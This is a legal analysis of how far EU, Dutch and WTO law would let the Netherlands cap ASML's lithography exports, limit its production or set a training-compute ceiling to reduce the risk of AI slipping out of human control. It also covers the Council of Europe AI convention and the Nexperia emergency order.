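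Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives governments more freedom, but for fewer products. A member state may take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests if they concern the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. These measures must not distort competition within the EU in products not meant for specifically military purposes. A lithography machine that prints phone chips is not war material, even if an army could use some of the chips. In *Leifer* the judges did not have to decide whether an earlier version of this article could cover dual-use goods, because the export regulation already gave Germany what it needed.

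### Refusing a machine to a military supplier

Suppose Dutch officials learn that a Chinese factory makes chips for missile guidance and refuse ASML a licence to sell the factory an immersion DUV machine. The case would closely resemble *Werner*. The Dual-Use Regulation lets the officials decide, the danger comes from a known military programme, and the refusal affects one buyer. ASML might suggest a milder measure, such as a written promise that the factory will serve only civilian customers. The officials could reply that they cannot enforce such a promise in China, and that *Leifer* allows them to require the exporter to prove civilian use.

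The government's motives could cause more trouble for a public-security justification. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* (Poli, 2023), a legal analysis of the first Dutch controls on DUV machines, quotes the three aims that Schreinemacher gave parliament in March 2023. The minister wanted to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve the country's technological lead. A law firm wrote on JD Supra that it expected officials to weigh each licence application against all three.

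EU judges do not accept a purely economic aim as a reason to restrict trade, and protecting a technological lead looks rather like such an aim. The published order is easier to defend because the passage quoted by the Dutch law firm Kneppelhout bases the controls on public security, including international peace and stability. That wording is close to the Court's in *Werner*.

Poli concludes that the Netherlands seems to have acted within its powers, having consulted the Commission and the other member states. Poli also thinks governments should coordinate such decisions at EU level even when only one of them has the technology.

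### A cap that applies to every buyer

Suppose the minister limits ASML to exporting 50 EUV machines a year, whoever the customers are, because more computing power could bring about AI that people cannot control sooner.

The Dutch government could argue that a threat to public security need not come from an enemy. In *Campus Oil*, a 1984 case that the Court cited in *Richardt*, Ireland required petrol importers to buy part of their supply from a state-owned refinery. The Court accepted that this could serve public security, because a country without fuel cannot run its essential services. The rule burdened every importer, although none had done anything dangerous. An AI system that disabled power grids or hospitals would threaten the same services. The Commission would also find it awkward to dismiss the danger in court, since the AI Act and its code of practice both recognise loss of control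 as a risk.

Checking each buyer would not help much, because even a trusted chipmaker cannot know which model trained on its chips will prove dangerous. An EUV machine also works for many years after delivery, so a government that waited for proof might act too late. Judges are not experts on AI, so the minister could ask them for the discretion they gave officials in *Leifer*.

ASML's lawyers would probably argue first that the machine is not directly linked to the harm. In Richardt and Werner, officials could say where the machine and the furnace were going and why that worried them. At least a chipmaker, a chip designer, a data centre and a developer stand between an EUV machine and an AI disaster, and most of the chips will never contribute to one. The Court has required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat in cases on other kinds of restrictions, and the Dutch security services'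 2024 analysis would make such a threat hard to show.

They could also argue that the cap would do little. If chipmakers had 280 EUV machines and bought 70 more each year, they would have 490 after three years. With a cap of 50 a year, they would have 430, or 12% fewer. At the prices in Patel's example, ASML would lose almost $7 billion in sales a year. AI companies might hardly notice at first, because TSMC can sell scarce EUV capacity to the customers who pay most, and AI companies can usually outbid makers of phones and laptops. The cap could therefore raise phone prices well before it delayed a training run.

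The government could reply that AI accounts for much of the growth in demand, so a cap would eventually slow AI development. It would still have to explain why it chose 50 machines and not 40 or 60. In *Campus Oil*, Ireland could reserve no more of the market than it needed to secure a minimum supply of fuel and keep the refinery available for a crisis, and those amounts can be estimated. But nobody knows how many EUV machines the world can safely have, and the number would change whenever developers found a way to train models with fewer chips.

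Buyers inside the EU would also pose a problem, whether or not the cap covered them. The European Court of Justice expects a government to pursue its aim consistently, and a cap that exempted Intel's factory in Ireland would leave out machines whose chips could train the same models. A cap that included Ireland would restrict trade within the EU, which the Court allowed in *Richardt* only as far as absolutely necessary. ASML could also argue that the government is inconsistent if it worries about computing power but wants Europe to make more AI chips.

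Finally, other measures would burden harmless trade less. Governments could register large data centres or limit training runs without affecting phone makers. The Dutch government could fairly answer that it cannot inspect a data centre in Texas or rewrite the AI Act, and that a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works as well. That answer is weaker for a measure the minister might be able to take alone, such as making an EUV licence conditional on the chipmaker reporting who buys large numbers of AI accelerators. A judge would ask why the government had not tried that first.

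The cap would probably fail in court on the present evidence. The judges could well accept that uncontrolled AI is a matter of public security and still find the cap disproportionate.

### How a challenge would reach the judges

ASML could not appeal to a Dutch administrative court against a general order setting the cap. It would have to apply for a licence for the 51st machine, object when the minister refused, and then appeal, probably to the North Holland district court, which hears customs cases. In that appeal it could argue that the cap itself was unlawful. It might also be able to sue the state in the civil court in The Hague.

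A Dutch court can ask the Court of Justice what EU law means, and a court of last resort normally has to if the answer is unclear. The three older cases all reached the Court of Justice this way, after a seizure, a refused licence and a prosecution. The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide whether the restriction is proportionate. The Frankfurt judges waited from February 1994 to October 1995 for an answer, and Richardt waited more than six years after the seizure for a ruling. Unless a judge suspended the cap during the proceedings, ASML would lose sales throughout.

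The Commission could also challenge the cap through an infringement procedure. It would send the Dutch government a formal letter and then a reasoned opinion. If the government kept the cap, the Commission could take the Netherlands to the Court of Justice, which would assess proportionality itself. The Court could suspend the cap while it considered the case, and fine the Netherlands if the government later ignored the ruling. Another member state, perhaps one that wanted EUV machines for its own chip factory, could bring such a case too.

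If the Netherlands relied on Article 346, the Commission could skip the formal letters that usually come first and go straight to the Court of Justice, which would rule behind closed doors. The government could then discuss secret intelligence more freely, but that would help only if it had intelligence about AI.

### World trade law

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, forbids most limits on exports other than taxes and duties, expressly including quotas and export licences. The EU's judges used it in *Werner* to interpret European export law, but a company normally cannot ask them to strike down a measure for breaching it. Another government would have to complain to the WTO. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States are all members and would all lose machines under the cap. The Dutch could say that the cap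 treated every country alike, unlike a refusal aimed at China, but it would still be a quota, which Article XI forbids.

The security exceptions in Article XXI let a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. The two relevant here are trade in goods that supply a military establishment and "war or other emergency in international relations". Several WTO panels have examined the emergency exception since 2019 and confined it to such situations, according to *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024). In a dispute over American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, the panel also required the US to say which situation it was relying on. Kim (2025), writing about American chip subsidies, reads the rulings as requiring war or a complete break in diplomatic,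 trade and political relations.

The US government rejects this kind of review. *The Battle for Semiconductor Supremacy* (Fowler, 2025) reports that Washington considers China's complaint about American chip controls "non-justiciable", meaning that no panel may judge it. China filed the complaint in December 2022, and it has not reached a panel. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that the WTO and its predecessor have never properly settled whether export controls for national security break the basic trade rules, and calls the legality of the American controls "a surprisingly close call".

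Svetlicinii and Su think the exception for military supplies is the right one for peacetime chip controls. They read it as containing a "purpose test", which requires a government to show that the goods are traded for military use. The Dutch could probably pass that test when refusing a machine to a missile supplier, but they would fail it with the cap because the cap is meant to prevent an accident with civilian AI. The emergency exception would not fit easily either, because a model that escapes its developer's control is not obviously a crisis between countries. Kawase (2025), in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Restrictions on China*, asks whether Article XXI allows sweeping long-term restrictions on chips or only strict, narrow ones. If it allows only narrow ones, the cap would be even harder to justify.

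The Netherlands might have a stronger case under a different exception, in Article XX of the GATT, for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A panel would then ask, much as a European judge would, whether the Netherlands could have used a milder measure. The GATT also allows action that countries take under the UN Charter to maintain peace. A binding cap from the UN Security Council would therefore solve most of the trade-law problem, though either the US or China could veto it.

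### A test case

The government could find out whether AI risk counts as public security without imposing a cap. The minister could attach a condition to a single EUV licence, such as requiring the chipmaker to report large sales of AI accelerators, and cite loss of control over AI as the reason. If ASML challenged the condition, the Dutch court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. But ASML might prefer to accept a mild condition, in which case no court would rule on the question.

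A favourable ruling would not be enough to justify a cap. The government would also need a new assessment from its security services explaining how AI might escape control and why the danger was now serious. It would need an estimate of how long withholding a given number of machines would delay dangerous AI systems, allowing for better training methods and for chipmakers switching capacity from phone chips to AI chips. The case would be stronger if reporting rules had already failed.

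EU lawmakers could settle the meaning of security sooner by naming loss of control over AI as a ground for export controls in the Dual-Use Regulation. If they also let member states set quotas for listed machines, the minister would no longer have to rely on Article 10, but would still have to justify the number 50.

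## Which chip and AI promises the Netherlands could keep alone

If a Dutch cabinet persuaded the judges that AI risk was a matter of public security and then wanted to offer other governments a deal on chips, it would need the power both to make the promise and to carry it out. Under EU law, a country can have one of these powers without the other.

### When a member state may not sign

Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out when the EU may conclude treaties with other countries, and Article 3 sets out when only the EU may do so. Trade is the simplest case, because under Article 207 only the EU could conclude a treaty capping exports of EUV machines. On other subjects, Article 3(2) gives the EU sole power if an EU law provides for the treaty, if the EU needs the treaty to use its internal powers, or if the treaty may affect common EU rules, which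 is the condition behind most disputes.

That test comes from case 22/70, which was about lorry drivers. In the 1960s European governments were negotiating an agreement, known as ERTA, on how long drivers on international routes could work before they had to rest. The European Community adopted its own rules in 1969, but its six member states went on negotiating separately, and the Commission sued. The Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that once common rules exist, member states may not, individually or together, make commitments to outside countries that affect those rules. The Commission still lost, because the talks had started years earlier and a late change of negotiator might have wrecked them.

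The Netherlands has broken this rule. In 1992 it agreed with the United States to open their aviation markets to each other's airlines. In 2007 the Court found that parts of the deal, including those on air fares and computer reservation systems, intruded on matters the EU already regulated. By then the agreement had lasted almost 15 years, so a government can break the rule for a while if its partner accepts a treaty that may not last.

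Many treaties cover both EU and national matters. The EU and its member states usually sign these together as "mixed agreements", and each state ratifies them under its own constitution. This can give a small country a lot of power over a treaty. In April 2016, Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum. The agreement could not take full effect until the Dutch parliament approved it the following year, after EU leaders had agreed on a text that addressed Dutch objections.

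Even when a member state has the power to act, the Treaty on European Union requires it to cooperate sincerely with the EU. In 2005 Sweden thought the EU was moving too slowly on PFOS, a toxic chemical, and proposed adding it to a worldwide treaty on pollutants that both Sweden and the EU had joined. Environmental policy is a shared competence, but the Court ruled in 2010 that Sweden had breached its duty to cooperate, because the member states had a common strategy that left PFOS out for the time being. A Dutch minister who proposed a worldwide limit on training compute while the EU was still working out its position could face the same complaint.

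### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU has already had to decide who may join an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member countries, including all 27 EU member states. Between June 2022 and March 2024, one of its committees wrote a convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024, as did the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries. The Netherlands did not sign, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists no other EU member state as a signatory (Verdragenbank, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*).

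The Commission's reasoning follows *ERTA*. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) compares the convention with the AI Act and finds that their scope largely overlaps. Both define an AI system in the same way, apply to public bodies and companies, and exclude national security, military AI and most research. According to the case law the Commission cites, a treaty may affect common rules if EU law already covers most of its subject. The Commission concludes that the EU has exclusive power and should join without its member states.

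When the Council voted in August 2024 on signing the convention, 24 governments were in favour and three abstained. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) does not name the three, so the Dutch vote is not public. In a statement attached to the result, Portugal argued that the subject was a shared competence, especially where the AI Act does not apply. It also pointed out that the convention does not completely exclude national security, since governments must still respect international human rights law when they use AI for that purpose.

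Italy made a similar argument a year later, when all the governments voted to ask the European Parliament for its consent. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), Italy added that the AI Act itself needs national legislation to work fully. Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

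The final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), adopts the Commission's position. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and was then the only party to have done so. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe.

The member states kept three things. National security remains their responsibility, and the Commission should not discuss it at meetings of the convention's parties. Each government may send one representative to those meetings as part of the EU delegation. If the EU fails to obtain 27 votes there, one for each member state, the Commission should propose letting the states join too. France and Italy both insisted on this. The Netherlands could then become a party, but only with the EU's authorization.

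The convention also obliges its parties to assess whether some uses of AI should be banned or placed under a moratorium. The EU makes that assessment for the Netherlands, so persuading a Dutch cabinet would not be enough for Dassen to pursue an international ban through the convention.

Governments can still argue about each future AI treaty separately, depending on what it covers, because the Council's decision did not hand all of them to the EU.

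### Six pledges

A Dutch cabinet that wanted to limit AI through chips and computing power could consider six promises, which differ mainly in who would have to approve them:

| Pledge | Legal instrument | Who decides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse licences for one country | Licence decisions under the Dual-Use Regulation | Dutch trade minister | Each refusal needs its own reasons |
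| Annual quota on all exports outside the EU | EU regulation under Article 207 | Council and European Parliament, on a Commission proposal | Exclusive EU competence |
| Limit deliveries to chip plants in Germany or Ireland | Dutch law | Dutch cabinet and parliament | Free movement of goods |
| Ceiling on ASML's production | Dutch law | Dutch cabinet and parliament | Effect on exports |
| National ceiling on training compute | Dutch law | Dutch cabinet and parliament | AI Act |
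| Treaty containing all of these | EU or mixed agreement under Article 218 | Council, with the European Parliament's consent, and national parliaments if mixed | The Netherlands may not sign the trade part alone |

The Netherlands already does the first of these for exports of EUV machines to China. The minister could announce that the policy will continue, and because ASML has no competitor in EUV, no other country could supply the machines instead. A customer refused a DUV machine might turn to Nikon in Japan. The minister could not promise to reject every future application unread, because Dutch administrative law requires officials to depart from a policy when special circumstances would make its effects disproportionate. That duty probably still leaves plenty of room to keep refusing applications for a machine as sensitive as an EUV scanner.

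A quota on all exports needs an EU law, unless the Commission can use its power to restrict exports under an existing international commitment. The minister might try to get the same result quietly by granting 50 licences a year and leaving the other applications undecided, but ASML could then go to court over the delay.

### Deliveries to Ireland and output in Veldhoven

An export quota would also leave sales within the EU unlimited. If chipmakers could get only 50 machines a year outside the EU, some would build their next factories in Europe and ship the chips from there. Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland already uses EUV, while TSMC's joint venture in Dresden plans to make older kinds of chip with DUV machines. The government could close this loophole by limiting deliveries within the EU too.

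Article 35 TFEU, which bans export restrictions between member states, is an obstacle to a Dutch limit on shipping lithography machines within the EU. The Dual-Use Regulation normally requires licences for transfers inside the EU only for a short list of very sensitive items, such as stealth and missile technology. Lithography machines are not on that list, so ASML needs no licence to send one to Leixlip, Ireland, and the minister has no application to refuse. A limit would also work against the EU's chip policy, which aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030.

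A ceiling on ASML's total production might survive Article 35 more easily because of a 1979 Court of Justice ruling. The Netherlands had banned sausage makers from processing horsemeat, partly because some foreign customers objected to it and might have stopped buying Dutch sausages. Groenveld, a manufacturer that wanted to make horsemeat sausages, argued that the ban restricted exports. The Court upheld the ban because it applied equally to sausages for the Dutch market and for export.

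A production ceiling would also apply to every machine, wherever the buyer was. But unlike the sausage makers, ASML has no Dutch customers that mass-produce chips with EUV, so the ceiling would in practice restrict only exports. In a 2008 Belgian case on distance selling, the Court looked at practical effects and found that a rule for all sellers could restrict exports if it burdened cross-border sales more than domestic ones. The Commission could use that ruling against a ceiling. It could also argue that the ceiling was an export quota under another name, which would bring the measure back under trade policy.

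The Netherlands has restricted an industry for a global cause before. A 2019 law bans the use of coal to generate electricity from 2030 at the latest. The energy companies RWE and Uniper, which had recently built coal plants, demanded compensation, but a court in The Hague rejected their claims in 2022. It found that they could have foreseen stricter climate policy and that the law gave them years to adapt. ASML could fairly argue that it had no such warning, since the government promised €2.5 billion for the Eindhoven region in 2024, largely to persuade ASML to keep growing there. A limit on EUV machines would also lack a basis like the agreed emission targets behind climate policy, because no government has agreed on how many machines are safe.

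### If the companies agreed among themselves

The cabinet might prefer that ASML and its customers limit output voluntarily, without a law, but Article 101 TFEU forbids agreements between companies that limit production and restrict competition. ASML would take a risk even by limiting output alone, because Article 102 forbids a dominant company from abusing its position by limiting production in a way that harms consumers.

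Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101 if its benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share of them. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because this would cut pollution and customers' electricity bills. The Dutch competition authority was stricter in 2013, when energy companies agreed to close five old coal plants as part of a national energy deal. It calculated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers more than the cleaner air was worth to them. The government later closed the plants through efficiency rules.

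Competition law would probably block an agreement between companies to make fewer chip machines, as it did the agreement to close coal plants. Chip buyers would pay more straight away, and to justify this the companies would have to put a value on a small reduction in a risk that nobody can measure. If the minister encouraged the deal anyway, the state could itself breach EU law, which forbids governments to require or promote cartels. A law that left the companies no choice would be safer for them.

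### How far the Nexperia order went

The Dutch government has emergency powers over companies, and it has used them against the chipmaker Nexperia. The company makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics and has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019. On 30 September 2025, economic affairs minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used in this way before.

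The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), dated 14 October, gives the reason for the order against Nexperia. The minister, Karremans, had received signs that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that the executive owned. Karremans feared Europe would lose the factories and the knowledge. According to the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, the order barred Nexperia for one year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. In practice, this let the minister block harmful decisions.

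In a second letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 19 November, Karremans insisted that the government had not taken over the company. He said normal production and exports could continue, and had to, at every factory worldwide.

The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam went further than the minister. At the request of several Nexperia directors, it suspended the chief executive and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that the court ordered an investigation in February 2026 and upheld the suspension. In November it ordered extra measures against interference by Wingtech (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). The officials it appointed will now find out whether investors want to buy a stake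 (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). The court's powers come from company law and depend on doubts about how managers run a firm, so a minister could not use them against a well-run ASML for making too many machines.

The 1952 act looks more useful at first. Its original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), lets a minister forbid an owner to change, move, consume or process goods without permission. It also lets a minister order specified changes or proper maintenance. "Goods" includes intangible property, and an order may require action outside the Netherlands. In theory, a minister could stop ASML's production line by forbidding the company to install lenses without permission.

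The definition of an emergency might not be much of an obstacle either. In answers published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025), Karremans said that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as an emergency. The emergency need not be in sight as long as it is conceivable. A disaster caused by uncontrolled AI would arguably meet that test.

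Every order under the act has to help keep goods available for an emergency, and a production ceiling would make them scarcer. A judge would probably see a ceiling as a misuse of the act, however serious the emergency. But the act might help stop ASML from escaping a ceiling by moving its EUV assembly to the United States, because the minister could argue, as with Nexperia, that Europe was about to lose production and knowledge it needed.

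An order could also be expensive, because the 1952 text obliges the state to compensate owners for the damage it causes. Nexperia's owner has reportedly started the process for an arbitration claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* considers a claim of expropriation doubtful, partly because the minister had not yet blocked any major decision. It gives more weight to the argument that the Netherlands treated the investor unfairly by stretching a law intended for war and similar emergencies. EU law also applies, and Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025) points out that the Dutch government would have to prove a sufficiently serious threat.

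The Nexperia order shows that a Dutch minister can act against a chip company within days and without asking Brussels. Karremans told Germany and Britain very early, because Nexperia has factories there, and told the Commission soon afterwards. The public learned of the order only when others disclosed it 12 days later. Karremans suspended it after 50 days, when China had begun to let Nexperia's chips out again. Nexperia still had to report transfers of production equipment and knowledge between its sites. The court's measures made it easier to suspend the order, but China's export ban had also hurt European carmakers badly.

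In the November letter, Karremans criticised that ban, writing that export control exists to stop the spread of dangerous technology and that governments should use it as precisely as possible and for clear security reasons. This criticism would be awkward for a Dutch cabinet planning a quota.

### A Dutch ceiling on training compute

A ceiling on training compute would not restrict trade in machines. The Dutch parliament could forbid anyone in the Netherlands to train a model with more than, say, 10^24 operations, if the AI Act permits such a law.

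The Commission could argue that the AI Act does not allow the Netherlands to ban the training of the largest AI models. The Act is meant to give companies the same rules throughout the EU, and its first recital rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. For the largest models, EU lawmakers chose safety duties rather than a ban on training, and a Dutch ban would replace that choice with a stricter one.

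The Netherlands has a reasonable answer. Training normally takes place before a model goes on the market, when the Act's exemption for research and development applies. The recital also mentions only AI systems, not the models inside them. A Dutch law that restricted training but let companies sell any model that complied with the Act would leave the common market largely intact. The Commission could reply that some duties, such as reporting a model that will cross the threshold, already apply during development. Judges could rule for either side, and the Dutch case would be much weaker if the law also banned the sale of large models trained elsewhere.

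If the Act does cover the subject, Article 114 TFEU allows a narrow exception. A member state can ask the Commission to approve a stricter national rule if it has new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or workplaces and the problem is specific to that country. The Netherlands tried this in 2005 with stricter soot limits for diesel vehicles, citing its poor air quality. The Commission refused, and the Court annulled the refusal three years later because the Commission had not properly examined Dutch data. Runaway AI would threaten all countries alike, so this exception almost certainly would not apply.

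The AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Dutch government can limit what its own armed forces and intelligence services train. It could promise other countries today that they will stay below 10^24 operations, without approval from any EU institution. It cannot use the exclusion to regulate companies, because a commercial model does not fall outside the Act just because a minister thinks it endangers the country.

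None of these ceilings would slow AI much. Under a ceiling of 10^24 operations, a developer could still train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. Anyone who wanted to exceed the ceiling could rent computers in Germany. A Dutch ceiling would matter mainly as an example for others, or as one country's part of a wider agreement.

### The votes behind a treaty

A treaty that combined export quotas, production ceilings and compute limits would be harder to classify than the Council of Europe's convention. The export quotas would fall under EU competence. The compute limits would overlap with the AI Act but also cover training before a model reaches the market, so Portugal's argument for shared competence would be stronger than it was in 2024. The convention exempts armies, but a treaty against dangerous AI could hardly do the same. Member states would then have to promise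 to restrain their own armed forces, so the treaty would probably be a mixed agreement.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of weapons, shows another way to involve both the EU and its member states. Only states could join it, although parts of it fell under the EU's exclusive powers. In 2014 the Council therefore authorised the member states to ratify those parts in the EU's interest, and the Netherlands did so. The Netherlands could sign a chip treaty in the same way, with the EU's permission.

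For an EU treaty, the Commission recommends opening talks, the Council authorises them, and the Commission usually negotiates. The Council then decides whether to sign and, normally with the European Parliament's consent, whether to give final approval. On trade and the internal market, the Council mostly decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands has about 18 million of the EU's 450 million people, or 4%. To get a quota on EUV exports through the Council, it would need at least 14 other governments representing another 61% of the population.

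Governments can block a proposal if at least four of them oppose it and together they have more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany has about 19% and France about 15%, so with the Netherlands they would have 38%, but they would still need a fourth government. Ireland, with about 1%, would be enough. For the same reason, the three abstentions in 2024 could not have stopped the EU from signing the AI convention, even if they had come from the three largest countries.

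The Netherlands could lose the vote whichever side it took. If it wanted a quota, Germany, where the company that makes ASML's optics is based, and Ireland, which has an Intel plant, would have economic reasons to seek two more governments to help block it. If it opposed a quota, the other governments could adopt one anyway, and the EU would have promised to limit ASML's exports without the consent of the country where ASML makes its machines.

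The Netherlands could have a veto in two cases. If the treaty were a mixed agreement, the Dutch parliament would have to ratify the national part. If it were mainly about foreign and security policy, the Council would decide unanimously. The Commission would look for the treaty's main purpose, as it did with the AI convention, so Dutch diplomats would have good reason to care how the preamble describes that purpose. A text written like an arms-control agreement might need every government's support, while one written as a trade agreement might not.

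### Promises without a treaty

Governments often avoid these problems by making political promises, which create no legal duty. The Wassenaar Arrangement and Pax Silica both work this way. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted a summit in The Hague on military AI, after which more than 50 countries endorsed a call for its responsible use. The Netherlands needed no EU mandate, since the call was political and dealt with a field that member states control themselves.

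The Dutch could do something similar for chips by agreeing with other governments that each will adopt its own controls. A trade minister could say that the Netherlands will keep refusing EUV licences for a particular country, that its armed forces will keep to a compute ceiling, and that it will ask the Commission to propose an export quota. The Netherlands has the power to do all three. Announcing a worldwide quota of 50 machines as settled Dutch policy would be riskier, because Greece lost its case over ship security even though its proposal was not binding.

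The wording of a promise also matters under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by saying publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although it had signed nothing. A Dutch minister who wanted to keep a promise political would have to say so. If the minister signed a treaty without the power to do so, the Netherlands could still be bound, because international law rarely lets a government escape a treaty by pleading that its own law did not allow it to sign. The Netherlands might find it hard to use EU law as an excuse, and would then have an obligation to the United States or China that the EU required it to undo.

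Other governments would also want to know how long a political promise would last. The refusal to let EUV machines go to China has never rested on a published treaty, yet it has lasted through four Dutch cabinets since 2019. But it has had steady American support. A promise to restrict sales to Taiwan and the United States as well would face pressure from ASML's best customers, and the next minister could drop it without breaking any law.
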